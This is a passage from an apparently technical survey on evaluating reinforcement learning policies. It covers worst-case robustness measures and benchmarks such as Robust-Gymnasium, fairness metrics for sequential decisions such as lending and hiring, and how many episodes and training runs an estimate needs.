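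An evaluator should state whether a perturbation stays fixed during an episode or changes at every step, because memory helps an agent mainly when the perturbation stays fixed. ATLA-SA, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, gives the policy a memory of 100 steps so that it can recognize a lasting perturbation. It would largely lose this advantage if the perturbation kept changing.

The worst-case return can be very hard to calculate, even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves that for a general convex set of transition probabilities, deciding whether this return lies below a given value can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. In the proof, the agent has no choices and collects reward only in its starting state. The worst case is the choice of transitions, along the links of a network, that most delays the agent from getting back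 to the start. The return reaches its lowest possible value exactly when the network contains a round trip that passes through every state once. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a trip exists, which is a classic hard problem.

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that Nature can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the other states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that this restores the step-by-step equations of ordinary MDPs. The worst-case value $v(s)$ of a state then depends only on the values of the states that can follow it:

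$$v(s) = \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\, v(s')\right]$$

Assuming a rectangular set makes the calculation easier and the result more pessimistic. A real floor is about equally slippery in neighboring places, but a rectangular set includes floors that are slippery wherever the robot brakes and rough wherever it needs to glide. Xu and colleagues describe less pessimistic alternatives. Some sets tie the transitions of different states to a few shared factors. In a distributionally robust MDP, the worst case is chosen from a set of probability distributions over environments, and this set can exclude distributions that put too much weight on extreme environments.

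Few evaluators of neural-network policies calculate a worst case in this way. Most instead run the policy under a finite list of perturbations and report the lowest average return. Apart from sampling error, this number is never lower than the true minimum over the whole set of perturbations, so it tends to make the policy look more robust than it is.

### Measures that disagree

Let $J(\pi, \delta)$ be the return under a perturbation of size $\delta$, with $\delta = 0$ for nominal conditions. An evaluator can report this return directly, or divide it by the nominal return to get the fraction retained:

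$$\text{fraction retained} = \frac{J(\pi, \delta)}{J(\pi, 0)}$$

Another possibility is the worst return over a set of perturbations. Evaluators can also plot return against perturbation size and summarize the curve by the area under it, divided by the area that the policy would have if its return stayed at the nominal level:

$$\text{normalized area} = \frac{1}{\delta_{\max}\, J(\pi, 0)} \int_0^{\delta_{\max}} J(\pi, \delta)\, d\delta$$

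Suppose a perturbation of size 1 lowers Policy A's return from 100 to 70 and Policy B's from 60 to 57, and that both returns fall linearly as the perturbation grows.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 100 | 60 |
| Return at size 1 | 70 | 57 |
| Fraction retained at size 1 | 70% | 95% |
| Normalized area up to size 1 | 0.85 | 0.975 |
| Worst return up to size 2 | 40 | 54 |

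Policy B retains more of its performance and has the larger normalized area, but Policy A performs better at every size up to 1. A buyer who expects nothing larger should choose A. Policy B loses little partly because its performance was low to begin with. The lines cross at a size of about 1.5, beyond which B is also better in absolute terms. Each single number leaves out some of this information, all of which is in the curve.

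The fraction retained also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the designer adds 100 points to every episode, A retains 85% and B 98%, although neither policy behaves differently. With negative returns the fraction becomes misleading, because a fall from −50 to −100 counts as retaining 200%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by placing returns on a scale with two fixed reference points:

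$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

In Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert. A policy with an average return $\bar{R}$ of 1,607 therefore scores 50, regardless of how well it performed before the perturbation.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide a real case of disagreement. They used several attack methods to perturb the observations of trained policies at five sizes, including zero, and calculated the normalized area. In a simulated moon landing, a policy trained with the algorithm DQN scored between 0.79 and 0.92 under the three attacks, while one trained with PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47. The PPO policy thus appears to improve under attack. But it was already a poor policy, with a best average return in training of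 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN. Mohan and colleagues explain that small perturbations occasionally helped it by acting as noise, and they warn against reading the scores as genuine robustness.

In a highway driving task, the PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with and without each of six defenses. Mohan and colleagues count the task as largely robust. But a policy that ignored its observations would get the same score, so an evaluator should check that the PPO policy reacts to other cars before calling it robust.

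The most damaging attack differed between policies. In the landing task, a single-step attack left SAC, another standard algorithm, with a score of 0.97, while a repeated attack reduced it to 0.59. For DQN, the single-step attack did more damage than the repeated one. An evaluator who tried only one attack could badly overestimate the worst-case score of one of the two policies.

Defenses also need testing under nominal conditions. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score under the repeated attack from 0.59 to 0.75 in the landing task. In the driving task, where the attack had done no measurable harm, the same defense cut SAC's score from 1.00 to 0.53.

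### Robust-Gymnasium

Until recently, most researchers tested a robust algorithm in a few environments they chose themselves, often against only the type of perturbation it was meant to resist. Gu and colleagues built Robust-Gymnasium to make such tests comparable. It offers more than sixty tasks from eleven existing collections. The tasks cover simple games, walking robots, mazes, robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of agents, and some include safety constraints.

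A tester combines a task with one or more perturbations, which Gu and colleagues call disruptors. The observation disruptor alters the observed state or reward, the action disruptor alters the action, and the environment disruptor alters the dynamics or the surroundings. They can operate in four modes:

- Random disturbance adds normal or uniform noise.
- Adversarial disturbance lets any chosen algorithm select the perturbation.
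- Internal dynamic shift changes the robot itself, for example the length of its torso.
- External disturbance changes its surroundings, such as the wind, the position of a table or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

Only the environment disruptor supports the last two modes, and not every task supports every disruptor. The tester can also choose to apply the perturbation at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments, either throughout training or only in the test.

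Gu and colleagues tested the standard algorithms PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or to the action. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when noise was added only during testing. Two algorithms for teams of agents, MAPPO and IPPO, also did worse when noise affected the states, actions or rewards of all agents. MAPPO's performance dropped less when the noise affected only some of the agents.

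The robust algorithms had weaknesses too. OMPO, which was designed for changing dynamics, controlled a four-legged robot while gravity varied between one and two times its normal strength and the wind varied by 20% in either direction. Its return fell significantly compared with steady conditions, and it also fell in a second test that changed the body shape of a hopping robot. In two tasks with robot arms, Gu and colleagues varied features of the scene together, such as the color and position of an object to be lifted. RSC remained more stable in these tasks than the robust algorithms ATLA and DBC, although it learned slowly.

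In the adversarial test, a language model received the robot's current state and recent rewards, with instructions to return a slightly altered state. This lowered PPO's return on the four-legged robot more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did, and altering the state every 100 steps did more harm than altering it every 500. The comparison with noise is complicated because the noise averages 0.5, so it adds a systematic shift as well as random variation. The language model also did not search for the most harmful state, so its effect does not estimate the worst case.

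Gu and colleagues present these losses as learning curves and give no percentages, so the results show which algorithm lost more but not how much more. They used three training runs per algorithm for single agents and five for teams. In the tests of the robust algorithms, the perturbations were present during training, so those tests measure how well an algorithm learns under disturbance. Only the tests without noise in training provide evidence about how a trained policy handles a change that was absent from its training.

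### How large the losses are

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Robust-Gymnasium, measured how policies perform after training. Their main comparison tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 perturbations, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. They sorted the perturbations into four levels of severity. In the walking tasks, these levels correspond to changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction in gravity, body shape or motor strength.

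Both the robust and the standard algorithms scored lower as severity increased. The robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points on the 100-point scale at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, where improvement was most needed.

The robust methods don't explain all of the lead. One family, which learns from recorded data with the help of generative models, scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm. But all three of its members build on IQL, a strong standard algorithm, and they scored only 2.5 points above IQL itself (95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9). The two families that learn by interacting with an environment improved more clearly on their own base algorithms, by 5.5 and 6.6 points.

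A method's stated purpose was a poor guide to its strengths. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that perturbs observations, did best when either observations or actions were perturbed. DR-SAC, which trains under randomly varied dynamics, did best under changed dynamics and delayed execution. Neither comparison is entirely even. ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, against 2 million for standard PPO. In the walking tasks, DR-SAC had trained with changes of up to 10%, the mildest test level.

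Combined perturbations did more harm than any one alone. Chen and colleagues applied several perturbations at once to the strongest algorithm of each kind, using ranges from published robotics projects. Both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores. In the hopping task, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) was enough to cut the score by about two thirds. A robot that performs well when friction, load and delay change separately could still fail when all three change together.

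The most harmful perturbation varies by task. Chen and colleagues found that changed dynamics did the most damage in both of their combined tests. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to play the piano with simulated robot hands. They found that perturbed actions and a wrong starting position of the hands did the most harm, while changes in gravity and friction did less.

Such rankings also depend on how large each perturbation is, and there is no common unit for comparing different kinds. In one of Chen and colleagues' combined tests, a robot arm had to push an object while the mass of its parts varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the damping of its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. The sensor noise was only one eighth of each signal's normal variation, so it is not surprising that the dynamics mattered more.

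### Robustness and generalization

For self-driving cars, Xu and colleagues give interference with a camera as an example of a robustness problem, and driving in a new city, season or kind of weather as an example of generalization beyond the training conditions. The two categories overlap. Gu and colleagues regard robustness to a changed environment as a slight form of generalization, and Chen and colleagues' perturbations include moving the goal by 25 cm, which could count as either.

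A practical way to tell them apart is to consider what the agent should do after the change. A delivery robot with a noisy sensor still has to take the same parcels to the same rooms, so it should usually carry on with small corrections. In a new building, its old routes are useless and it has to find others.

Robustness and generalization are measured differently. A robustness test compares the polic's return under changed conditions with its nominal return on the same task. This comparison means little on a new task, which may be easier or harder than the old one. To measure generalization, evaluators instead test the policy on a varied set of tasks held out from training and compare the result with what a good policy could achieve on them.

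Severe perturbations need the same reference. Under doubled gravity, even a policy trained for those conditions may walk more slowly. If the best attainable return under a perturbation is $J^*(\delta)$, the avoidable loss is

$$J^*(\delta) - J(\pi, \delta)$$

If Policy A's return falls from 100 to 70 under perturbed conditions where the best possible return, $J^*$, is 72, better training could recover only 2 of the 30 lost points. Evaluators rarely know $J^*$, but they can estimate a lower bound on it by training a second policy under the perturbed conditions.

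Whether a condition counts as new also depends on the training. Chen and colleagues, in their tests of a humanoid robot, distinguish conditions inside, on the edge of and beyond the ranges used to train some of the policies. For example, those policies were trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and the test beyond the range used 80. Good results inside the range show that the policy learned to handle the conditions it was trained on, but give little evidence about how it would perform beyond them.

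### Choosing the perturbation set

One objection to all these measures is that the tester can decide the result by choosing the perturbations. Policy A beats Policy B if the tests stop at perturbations of size 1, but loses the worst-case comparison if they go up to size 2. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of noise and ranges can significantly affect how algorithms compare.

The objection is correct, so any claim that a policy is robust must say what it is robust to. But the choice of perturbations is not arbitrary, because where the policy will be used determines which ones matter. A warehouse robot will never operate under doubled gravity, but it will carry boxes of different weights, which the warehouse has on record.

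Chen and colleagues compared simulated test conditions with measurements from a real two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. A model guides the robot by turning camera images and instructions into movements. The robot's logs showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and an error of 0.020 radians in the commands. Both values match the second of the four levels in the simulated tests, so the first level was milder than the conditions measured on this robot and the last two were harsher.

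The results also show that intuition is a poor substitute for measurement. At the highest perturbation levels, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but had almost no effect on performance. An evaluator who judged these perturbations by how much they changed the images would have worried about brightness instead of blur.

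Combining separately measured ranges can misrepresent real conditions. Suppose an evaluator records seven quantities, such as load, friction and delay, and for each one takes the range that covers 95% of the measurements. If the quantities vary independently, all seven are within their ranges only $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ of the time, so a good worst-case return over the combined ranges would not apply to about 30% of real situations. If the quantities depend on one another, the combined ranges may also include combinations that never occur and make the policy look worse than it is.

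Past records cannot cover every condition, because floors get resurfaced, suppliers change their sensors, and attackers look for conditions that nobody has recorded. Testing somewhat beyond the measured range gives some protection against gradual change. Publishing the whole curve, with the measured conditions marked on it, also lets a buyer with a rougher floor or a slower network read off the return for those conditions.

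## Measuring fairness: who gains and who loses over time

The robustness tests in the previous section need only a return and a cost for each episode. To measure fairness, an evaluator also has to record whom each decision affected, which groups those people belong to and what happened to them afterwards.

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, add such records to the MDP. They keep a history of every state, action and reward, with feedback on whether the action was correct when this is known. Groups can overlap, and people can move between them, as when a bank customer travels and makes a purchase from another continent, so the history must also include each person's groups at the time of the decision.

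Feedback is usually the hardest part to obtain. An employer sees how well applicants work only if it hires them, and a card company can confirm a fraud only if someone checks the transaction or the customer reports it. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out that lenders know least about the groups they excluded in the past, so assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted harms those groups most. A lender could learn more by randomly accepting some of the applicants it is unsure about. But two people with the same features might then receive different decisions, which Lee and colleagues warn could violate discrimination law.

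The evaluator must also choose a period to examine. A card company may see transactions from some continents only at certain hours, so one hour of records might contain only one group. A full day would contain every group, but treatment that is fair over the whole day may still be unfair during parts of it.

### Gaps between groups

The group return gap is the difference between the average returns that a policy brings to two groups, $i$ and $j$:

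$$\text{gap}_{ij}(\pi) = |J_i(\pi) - J_j(\pi)|$$

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calculates each $J_g$ with the group's own starting states and transition function, because the same action can have different consequences for different groups. For example, a training course may help people less if they live far from the nearest employer.

The gap in return between groups shows who benefits only if the return measures benefit to the people concerned. A bank's reward is normally its profit, and it could earn the same profit from two groups by charging one of them much higher interest. The evaluator then needs a second reward function that measures what each decision is worth to the applicant.

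Even a good measure of benefit may not be enough, because a small gap between groups on one measure does not guarantee a small gap on another. Song and colleagues tested this in RiverSwim, where an agent swims along a chain of seven states and the transition probabilities differ between two groups. One task rewards reaching the far end, and the other rewards passing the third state on the way there. An existing algorithm that learned to keep the gap small on the first task produced a large gap on the second, although both tasks require swimming in the same direction.

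For yes-or-no decisions, evaluators can compare acceptance rates. Let $a_t = 1$ mean that the policy accepts a person at step $t$, let $y_t = 1$ mean that the person is qualified, and let $G$ be the person's group. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, study two conditions that must hold at every step. The first is demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates:

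$$P(a_t = 1 \mid G = i) = P(a_t = 1 \mid G = j)$$

The second is equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among qualified people:

$$P(a_t = 1 \mid y_t = 1, G = i) = P(a_t = 1 \mid y_t = 1, G = j)$$

An evaluator can check demographic parity from the decisions alone. Equal opportunity also requires knowing how many of the rejected people were qualified.

To apply either condition to a whole episode, the evaluator adds up the numbers over all steps before dividing. For equal opportunity, the rate for group $g$ is

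$$\frac{\sum_t (\text{qualified members of } g \text{ accepted at step } t)}{\sum_t (\text{qualified members of } g \text{ applying at step } t)}$$

For demographic parity, the sums include all applicants, qualified or not. Equal rates at every step do not guarantee equal rates over the episode. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants from both groups in spring and, with less money left, 40% from both in autumn. If 90 of Group A's 100 qualified applicants apply in spring and 90 of Group B's 100 apply in autumn, the lender accepts 76 from Group A and 44 from Group B. Conversely, a lender that accepts only Group A one month and only Group B the next can have equal rates over the year. An evaluator should therefore report both per-step and whole-episode results.

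### Similar people and better actions

Individual fairness requires a policy to treat similar people similarly. In the usual formal version, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, any two people $i$ and $j$ with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ must satisfy

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_i),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_j)\big) \le d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two people are, and $D$ measures how different their chances of each action are. If $d = 0.1$ and one applicant has a 70% chance of acceptance, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Choosing $d$ is difficult because someone has to decide, for instance, whether two years out of work make an applicant different from an otherwise identical one. Cimpean and colleagues leave sensitive features such as gender out of $d$, so that a difference in gender cannot justify a difference in treatment.

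Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule about actions. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the highest expected discounted return that the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At every step $t$ of learning, the agent's current policy $\pi_t$ must, with high probability, satisfy

$$Q^*(s, a) \ge Q^*(s, a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_t(a \mid s) \ge \pi_t(a' \mid s)$$

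An employer that follows this rule can prefer one pool of applicants to another only if the first brings a higher long-term return. It can therefore accept a short-term loss to recruit from an unfamiliar pool that will bring higher returns later.

The rule makes learning very slow, because an agent that does not yet know which action is best must choose all of them equally often. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of $n$ states. Moving right leads to the next state, and moving left leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. The agent cannot know whether moving right is better until it has seen the last state, so until then it must move left or right with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 moves to the right in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. Without the rule, an agent could get there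 in 19 steps. In general, with $k$ actions, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to $k^n$ under the rule, but only polynomially with $n$ for ordinary algorithms.

Jabbari and colleagues also tried two weaker rules. The first lets the agent choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, but learning time still grows exponentially with the number of states. The second applies only when one action is better than another by more than a chosen amount. It removes this exponential growth, but learning time is still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they prove that this is unavoidable. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so the improvement may be of little practical use. However, these are worst-case results, and few employers have to start over after a single wrong decision.

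The rule also offers limited protection. At least one policy with the highest return always satisfies it, so if the reward is profit, the rule allows an employer to prefer whichever group is more profitable. Cimpean and colleagues object that a card company could then justify checking one continent's customers more often because fraud is more common there. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could follow the rule by favoring Group A whenever A is better and choosing at random whenever B is better. They present the rule as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

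### Dividing a total among recipients

With many recipients, a list of gaps between pairs becomes unwieldy, and evaluators often summarize the whole distribution in one number. The simplest choice is the worst-off return, $\min_i x_i$, where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the returns of the $n$ recipients. In their survey, Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more flexible measure, the generalized Gini welfare function:

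$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_{(i)}, \qquad x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$$

The weights $w_i$ usually decrease, so that a gain for a worse-off recipient counts for more. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, $W$ is the return of the worst-off recipient. If all weights are $1/n$, $W$ is the average return.

Jain's index measures only how even the division is. Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed it in 1984 for shared computer systems:

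$$\text{Jain's index} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

If no amount is negative and at least one is positive, the index lies between $1/n$, when one recipient gets everything, and 1, when all get the same. For amounts of 6, 6 and 0, it is $12^2 / (3 \times 72) \approx 0.67$, because two of the three recipients split the total equally.

The table compares three divisions, with Gini weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

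| Returns | Total | Worst-off return | Generalized Gini | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 15 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.84 |

A division of 3, 4 and 8 leaves two recipients better off than 3, 3 and 3 and nobody worse off, yet it has a lower Jain's index. An evaluator who used the index alone would therefore choose 3, 3 and 3. The generalized Gini function avoids this mistake, but its weights are a value judgment. With these weights, 12 units shared by two people have the same value as 9 units shared by three.

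Jain's index has two further problems in reinforcement learning, where rewards are often negative and the zero point is arbitrary. Returns of 5 and −5 give an index of 0, which is outside the range of 0.5 to 1 for two recipients. Adding a constant to everyone's return also changes the index. Returns of 1 and 2 give 0.9, while 101 and 102 give 0.99998, although the gap is 1 in both cases. A designer could therefore make a policy look fairer by adding 100 points to every recipient's return. If the Gini weights add up to 1, the same change raises $W$ by 100 for every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

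Reuel and Ma list other measures with similar limits. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, contains the same information as Jain's index when the mean is positive, so it also depends on the zero point. The $\alpha$-fair utility sums $x_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the recipients, or $\log x_i$ at $\alpha = 1$. It equals the total return at $\alpha = 0$ and depends more on the worst-off return as $\alpha$ grows, but in general it also requires positive amounts. Researchers often apply such measures to teams of artificial agents, as in FairTest.

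### How equal decisions can widen a gap

All of these measures can look good at every step while one group falls further behind, because each decision changes the people who come back for the next one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of this process in lending. Let $p_g(x)$ be the share of group $g$ with credit score $x$, $q_g(x)$ the probability that the bank lends to them, and $\rho(x)$ the probability that they repay. The group's average score then changes by

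$$\Delta\mu_g = \sum_x p_g(x)\, q_g(x)\left[c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1 - \rho(x))\right]$$

where $c_+$ is the gain in score after repayment and $c_-$, a negative number, is the loss after default. Liu and colleagues speak of improvement if $\Delta\mu_g$ is positive, stagnation if it is zero and active harm if it is negative.

A small example shows how equal acceptance rates can cause harm. Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 67%, but the bank expects a profit only above 80%. In a large group, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. In a second group, one ninth the size, 20% of people have a 90% chance, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 50% chance.

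| Share of the small group that gets a loan | Small group's average score | Large group's average score | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (highest profit) | +7 | +28 | 21 |
| 40% (best for the small group) | +8 | +28 | 20 |
| 80% (demographic parity) | −2 | +28 | 30 |

The bank lends to 80% of the large group in every row. Under demographic parity, the most profitable common rate is also 80%, because profits from the large group outweigh losses on the small one. The bank then lends to many people with only a 50% chance of repaying, who lose 25 points each on average. The gap grows more than it would if the bank maximized profit without this constraint.

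Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or harm, and that in some cases only demographic parity causes harm. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score. The example satisfies this assumption because the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs to gain. A lender that profited from defaults might not satisfy it. The researchers also assume that a rejection has no effect on the score, and they model only one round. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, fairness constraints cause harm in fewer cases.

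In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) simulated many rounds of lending. They measured the gap in equal opportunity over the latest 300 steps and the distance between the two groups' distributions of credit scores. An agent trained with A-PPO, an algorithm that includes a standard fairness constraint, kept the opportunity gap below 0.1, but the distance between the distributions grew. Their own algorithm, F-PPO, also rewards steps that bring the distributions closer together. It kept the opportunity gap below 0.1 too, and the distance shrank. Both agents earned similar returns, so in this simulation the lender could maintain profit and equal opportunity without the groups' credit scores growing further apart.

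A similar conflict appears in a task where the agent assigns inspectors to several locations. A-PPO came closest to sending equal numbers to each location, but it was among the worst at evening out incident rates. Incidents can increase faster in some places than in others, so sending equal numbers of inspectors may leave some locations at higher risk. A third environment, where the agent distributes vaccines in a social network, compares the number of vaccines with the number of new infections in two communities.

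Delayed effects can also make a fairer policy better for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider a bank that minimizes

$$(1 - \lambda) \times \text{bank's loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

on historical data. On that data, a higher fairness weight $\lambda$ means less unfairness but a larger loss. After deployment, however, the bank's decisions change people's scores, and a policy with a higher $\lambda$ may turn out at least as good on both counts and better on one.

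Whether this happens depends partly on how the bank defines unfairness. If unfairness is the burden on the worst-off group, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every weight below some threshold is a poor choice for both sides, provided that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than if it had rejected them. If unfairness is instead the difference between the groups' burdens, the bank can also reduce it by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. The same result then requires the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group to outweigh its loss on the advantaged one.

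This result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues. In the lending example, borrowers at the bank's break-even point gain 20 points on average, so lending to somewhat riskier applicants can help the small group, but lending to 80% of it is too much. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that when a bank measures loss by prediction errors, its loss can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy. A lower loss therefore does not show that borrowers are better off.

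### Individuals and overlapping groups

A decision rule can treat groups equally and still treat individuals very unequally. An employer that hires the best half of the men and a random half of the women satisfies demographic parity, but equally qualified women get different decisions. Conversely, an employer whose hiring probability rises gradually with qualifications treats similar people similarly, but hires fewer people from a group with lower average qualifications.

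Cimpean and colleagues found examples of this in two simulations. In the first, an agent hires a team of 100 people from applicants modeled on the Belgian population. Agents trained only for reward had almost no gap between men and women on any of five group measures, but they scored lower on individual fairness. Agents trained for demographic parity also scored poorly on individual fairness. The researchers conclude that neither group fairness nor individual fairness guarantees the other. Agents trained for reward, one group measure and one individual measure together achieved high group fairness with only a small loss of reward.

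In the second simulation, an agent chooses which card transactions to check, and fraud is more common on one of two continents. The measures conflicted more here. Agents that put reward first did worse on predictive parity, which requires that the same share of checked transactions be fraudulent in each group. Agents that did well on one of the two individual measures also did badly on the other. The first compares action probabilities for all pairs of people, and the second compares each decision with those for the five most similar people. Cimpean and colleagues note that the first can be misleading, since an agent that ignores almost every transaction treats almost everyone alike.

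In the fraud simulation, measured individual fairness also depended strongly on the choice of $d$. Part of this may be an artifact, because the published formula uses all three versions of $d$ in the same way, even though one increases as people become more different and the other two increase as they become more similar.

In a further test, Cimpean and colleagues gave hiring agents a bonus of 0.1 for men, or for Belgian men, while also training them for demographic parity and individual fairness. Group fairness barely changed and individual fairness rose slightly, which led the researchers to suggest that the two mostly agree in hiring. However, the result shows that fairness training can offset a small bias in the reward. The test didn't measure the effect of the bias without that training.

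Group averages can also hide unequal treatment of subgroups. Suppose Belgian men and foreign women each receive an average return of 10, while Belgian women and foreign men each receive 2. If the four subgroups are equally large, men, women, Belgians and foreigners all average 6, so comparing by gender or by nationality alone does not reveal the difference.

Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations. Eaton and colleagues avoid this with a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator finds the group furthest below the required minimum return, and the learner trains on a reward that gives this group more weight. They also explain why raising the worst-off group's return can be better than making all groups' returns equal. If some policy gives every group a return of 5,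 the policy that is best for the worst-off group gives every group at least 5.

They tested the method on the network from the first section, where the most that every group can be guaranteed is about 0.055 per step. Guaranteeing this amount lowers the total reward by about 45%. The three groups in this network do not overlap, so the experiment does not test the method on intersecting groups.

The algorithm returns a mixture of policies that meets the minimum on average, so a single policy drawn from the mixture may fall far short. Eaton and colleagues offer a modified constraint that prevents good policies from compensating for bad ones. The minimum also applies to each group's total return, not its return per member. One of the three groups in their network is a single node, and that node is guaranteed the same minimum as groups with several nodes. With groups of people, an evaluator should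 usually divide each group's return by its number of members, though averages for small groups are uncertain.

### Which definition, and who should choose it

These definitions can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B are qualified. A policy that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, because its acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points. A policy can satisfy both definitions only if it accepts at least as many unqualified as qualified people from Group B. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in qualifications may find this reasonable, while someone who thinks decisions should reflect present qualifications will not.

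More data would not settle that disagreement. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) call fairness "essentially contested", because people's definitions rest on different theories of what is fair. They also note that most formal definitions cover only the people the system makes decisions about. A parole decision, for example, also affects the prisoner's children, who appear in none of the formulas above.

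Cimpean and colleagues want stakeholders who know the field to choose between trade-offs after seeing which are possible. Valdrighi and colleagues' results complicate this, because trade-offs calculated from historical data may change once the policy is in use. Hu and colleagues note that in some fields, such as employment, the law may already require equal treatment at each decision. Liu and colleagues suggest optimizing people's outcomes directly instead of equalizing decisions, but this requires predicting those outcomes accurately.

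The kind of decision narrows the choice of fairness measure. A scarce vaccine benefits nearly everyone who receives it, so it makes sense to measure each group's acceptance rate or the return of the worst-off group. A loan can harm the person who receives it, so the evaluator should follow borrowers over time. A fraud check mainly burdens honest customers, so it is natural to compare the share of honest customers checked in each group.

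The developer should not choose the fairness definition alone, and nobody should choose it after seeing the results, when it is easy to pick one that the policy happens to satisfy. Publishing the other measures too lets readers notice such a selection. This takes little extra work, because an evaluator can calculate most of them later from the same records. The main exception is equal opportunity. If nobody found out which rejected applicants were qualified, an evaluator can only estimate it by making assumptions about those applicants.

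## How many episodes and training runs an estimate needs

The safety, robustness and fairness measures described so far are estimates from a limited number of episodes, so testing the same policy again would give somewhat different numbers. Before relying on an estimate, an evaluator needs to know how far it could be from the true value.

### Episodes and training runs

Returns vary between episodes of the same policy and between policies from different training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the variation between runs to random initial weights, exploration and the order in which the agent sees its data, among other causes.

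Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of average return between policies from different training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. If a researcher trains $M$ policies and tests each for $N$ episodes, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{MN}}$$

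If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 10 and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ is 20, testing one policy for 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 10, while testing 20 policies for 10 episodes each gives 2.6. The second approach therefore estimates the algorithm's performance much more precisely, even though it uses only 200 episodes.

If a hospital wants to install one particular policy, only the variation between episodes matters, so the standard error is $\sigma_{\text{ep}}/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.2 after 10,000 episodes. A company that retrains its policy every month needs evidence from multiple training runs as well as multiple episodes, because a good result for this month's policy does not carry over to next month's.

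### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

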